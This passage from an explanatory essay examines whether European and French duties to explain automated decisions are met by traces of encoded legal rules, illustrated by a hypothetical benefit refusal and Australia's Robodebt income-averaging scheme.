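A separate, older French duty is relevant to the other steps. When an authority refuses a benefit that is a right for anyone who meets the conditions, it must state its legal and factual reasons in writing. For Ana, "Luis is your partner" states a legal conclusion without the supporting facts. An adequate statement would add that the authority relied on a shared address, a point she could easily respond to.

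Similar rights exist elsewhere. Brazil's data protection law lets people ask for the criteria behind an automated decision, and the laws of China and South Korea let them demand an explanation of certain decisions that affect them seriously. An agency that stores good traces could reuse much of the material under each of these laws. Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf, who described DataLex in 2022, expected the law to increasingly require some forms of explainability when encoded rules drive automated decisions.

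The table sets Ana's trace against the European duties.

| Duty | What the trace or encoding supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 13 and 14: the logic, when the authority obtains the data | The rules that will apply | A plain summary and the likely consequences |
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h): the procedure actually applied | The exact derivation, and a means of finding what would change it | A concise version, and how the data match made Luis a partner |
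| AI Act Article 86: the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The main elements | The role of any model that classified the facts first |
| French article L. 311-3-1: the four items | The parameters and operations | The sources of the data and the program's share in the decision |
| French duty to state reasons | The rule and the recorded fact, with the provision if coders linked it | The facts behind "partner" |

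Nothing in the table clearly requires the authority to justify its reading of the statute against the alternatives. The Court of Justice was concerned with how an organisation uses personal data, not with how it interprets legislation. The French duty requires an authority to give the legal grounds, which it can usually do by citing the provision. None of the four French items would have revealed that OpenFisca was missing the overseas exception.

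### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much damage an unexamined reading of the law can do. From 2015 the government used automated data matching to look for people who had been overpaid social security. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. If people did not supply details of their earnings, the scheme could divide the annual figure by 26 and treat the result as their income in every fortnight.

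Suppose somebody earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less half of any income above A$100.

```
Actual income while claiming:      0 a fortnight
    correct benefit                500
    overpayment                    0

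Averaged income:                   1,000 a fortnight
    reduction                      (1,000 − 100) / 2 = 450
    alleged overpayment            450 × 13 fortnights = 5,850
```

The person received the right amount but appears to owe A$5,850. The error arises whenever income is uneven, which is common among people who need unemployment benefits.

The scheme did not run on a defeasible reasoner, but its central rule would be easy to encode:

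```
average:  annual_income(a)         =>  income(fortnight, a / 26)
payslip:  payslip(fortnight, m)    =>  income(fortnight, m)
payslip > average
```

A trace of this encoding would clearly show the annual figure, the division and the alleged debt, and that the program had discarded `payslip` because it had no payslip. It could also show the recipient what would change the result, the kind of information that the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Robodebt's actual letters explained much less, and in 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised them as unclear, but better letters would not have made the debts lawful.

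The fault was in `average`, because social security law did not allow the government to establish a debt by assuming that income was spread evenly. Deanna Amato faced a demand for about A$2,750, but a recalculation from her actual earnings put the overpayment at A$1.48. In *Amato v Commonwealth*, which the government conceded in November 2019, the Federal Court declared that the information behind the demand could not have satisfied a decision-maker that the debt existed. In 2021 the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully asserted more than A$1.7 billion in debts against about 433,000 people.

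Ranking the two rules this way also shifted the burden of proof. Because `average` was the default, people had to find payslips that could be several years old to disprove a debt the government had not proved. A recipient who read the trace would probably have blamed the lost payslip. They would have found the real problem only by asking which section of the Act permitted the division by 26.

In 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the legislation, according to the royal commission that reported on the scheme in 2023. A public record of the coding step, including the authority for each rule and any advice against it, would have let the people who received the demands see that advice.

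### What Ana needs in order to appeal

An appeal can challenge any of the three steps, and each challenge needs different information. Ana does not dispute the arithmetic, but to show that Luis is her lodger, she needs to know that the authority recorded him as a partner, that its only evidence was the address, and what the law means by "partner". A person in a Robodebt case would have needed to know the statutory basis of the averaging rule.

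A useful notice would therefore contain:

- the decision, and the part that software played in it;
- the facts that mattered, each with its source and date;
- any legal description of those facts, such as "partner", with the test and the evidence for it;
- the rules applied, with their provisions, and the exceptions that did not apply;
- the changes in the facts that would reverse the result;
- any disputed reading, and who chose it;
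- the deadline for an appeal and the body that will hear it.

All of this would make a long letter, and the Court of Justice wants explanations to be concise. An authority could send one page with the main facts, the result and how to appeal, then provide the trace and the reasons for the coders' readings to anyone who asks. The page should mention any classification that decided the case, since people may not know to ask for it.

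The reviewer needs the power to depart from the encoding. An official who answers Ana's appeal by rerunning the program with the same facts will get the same refusal. The French rule that an algorithm alone may not decide an administrative appeal is meant to prevent this, although it can't ensure that the official thinks independently.

Winning one appeal may not help anyone else. Members of the Australian tribunal that hears social security cases were already setting aside debts based on averaging in 2017. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, and the government did not appeal against them but continued the practice until 2019. Encoded rules would make it easier to extend a correction to other cases. Once a tribunal had rejected a rule, an authority could find every past trace that used it, recalculate those cases and write to the people concerned, including those who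 never appealed. The duties described above require authorities to explain individual decisions, but not to find and correct other decisions that used the same rule.
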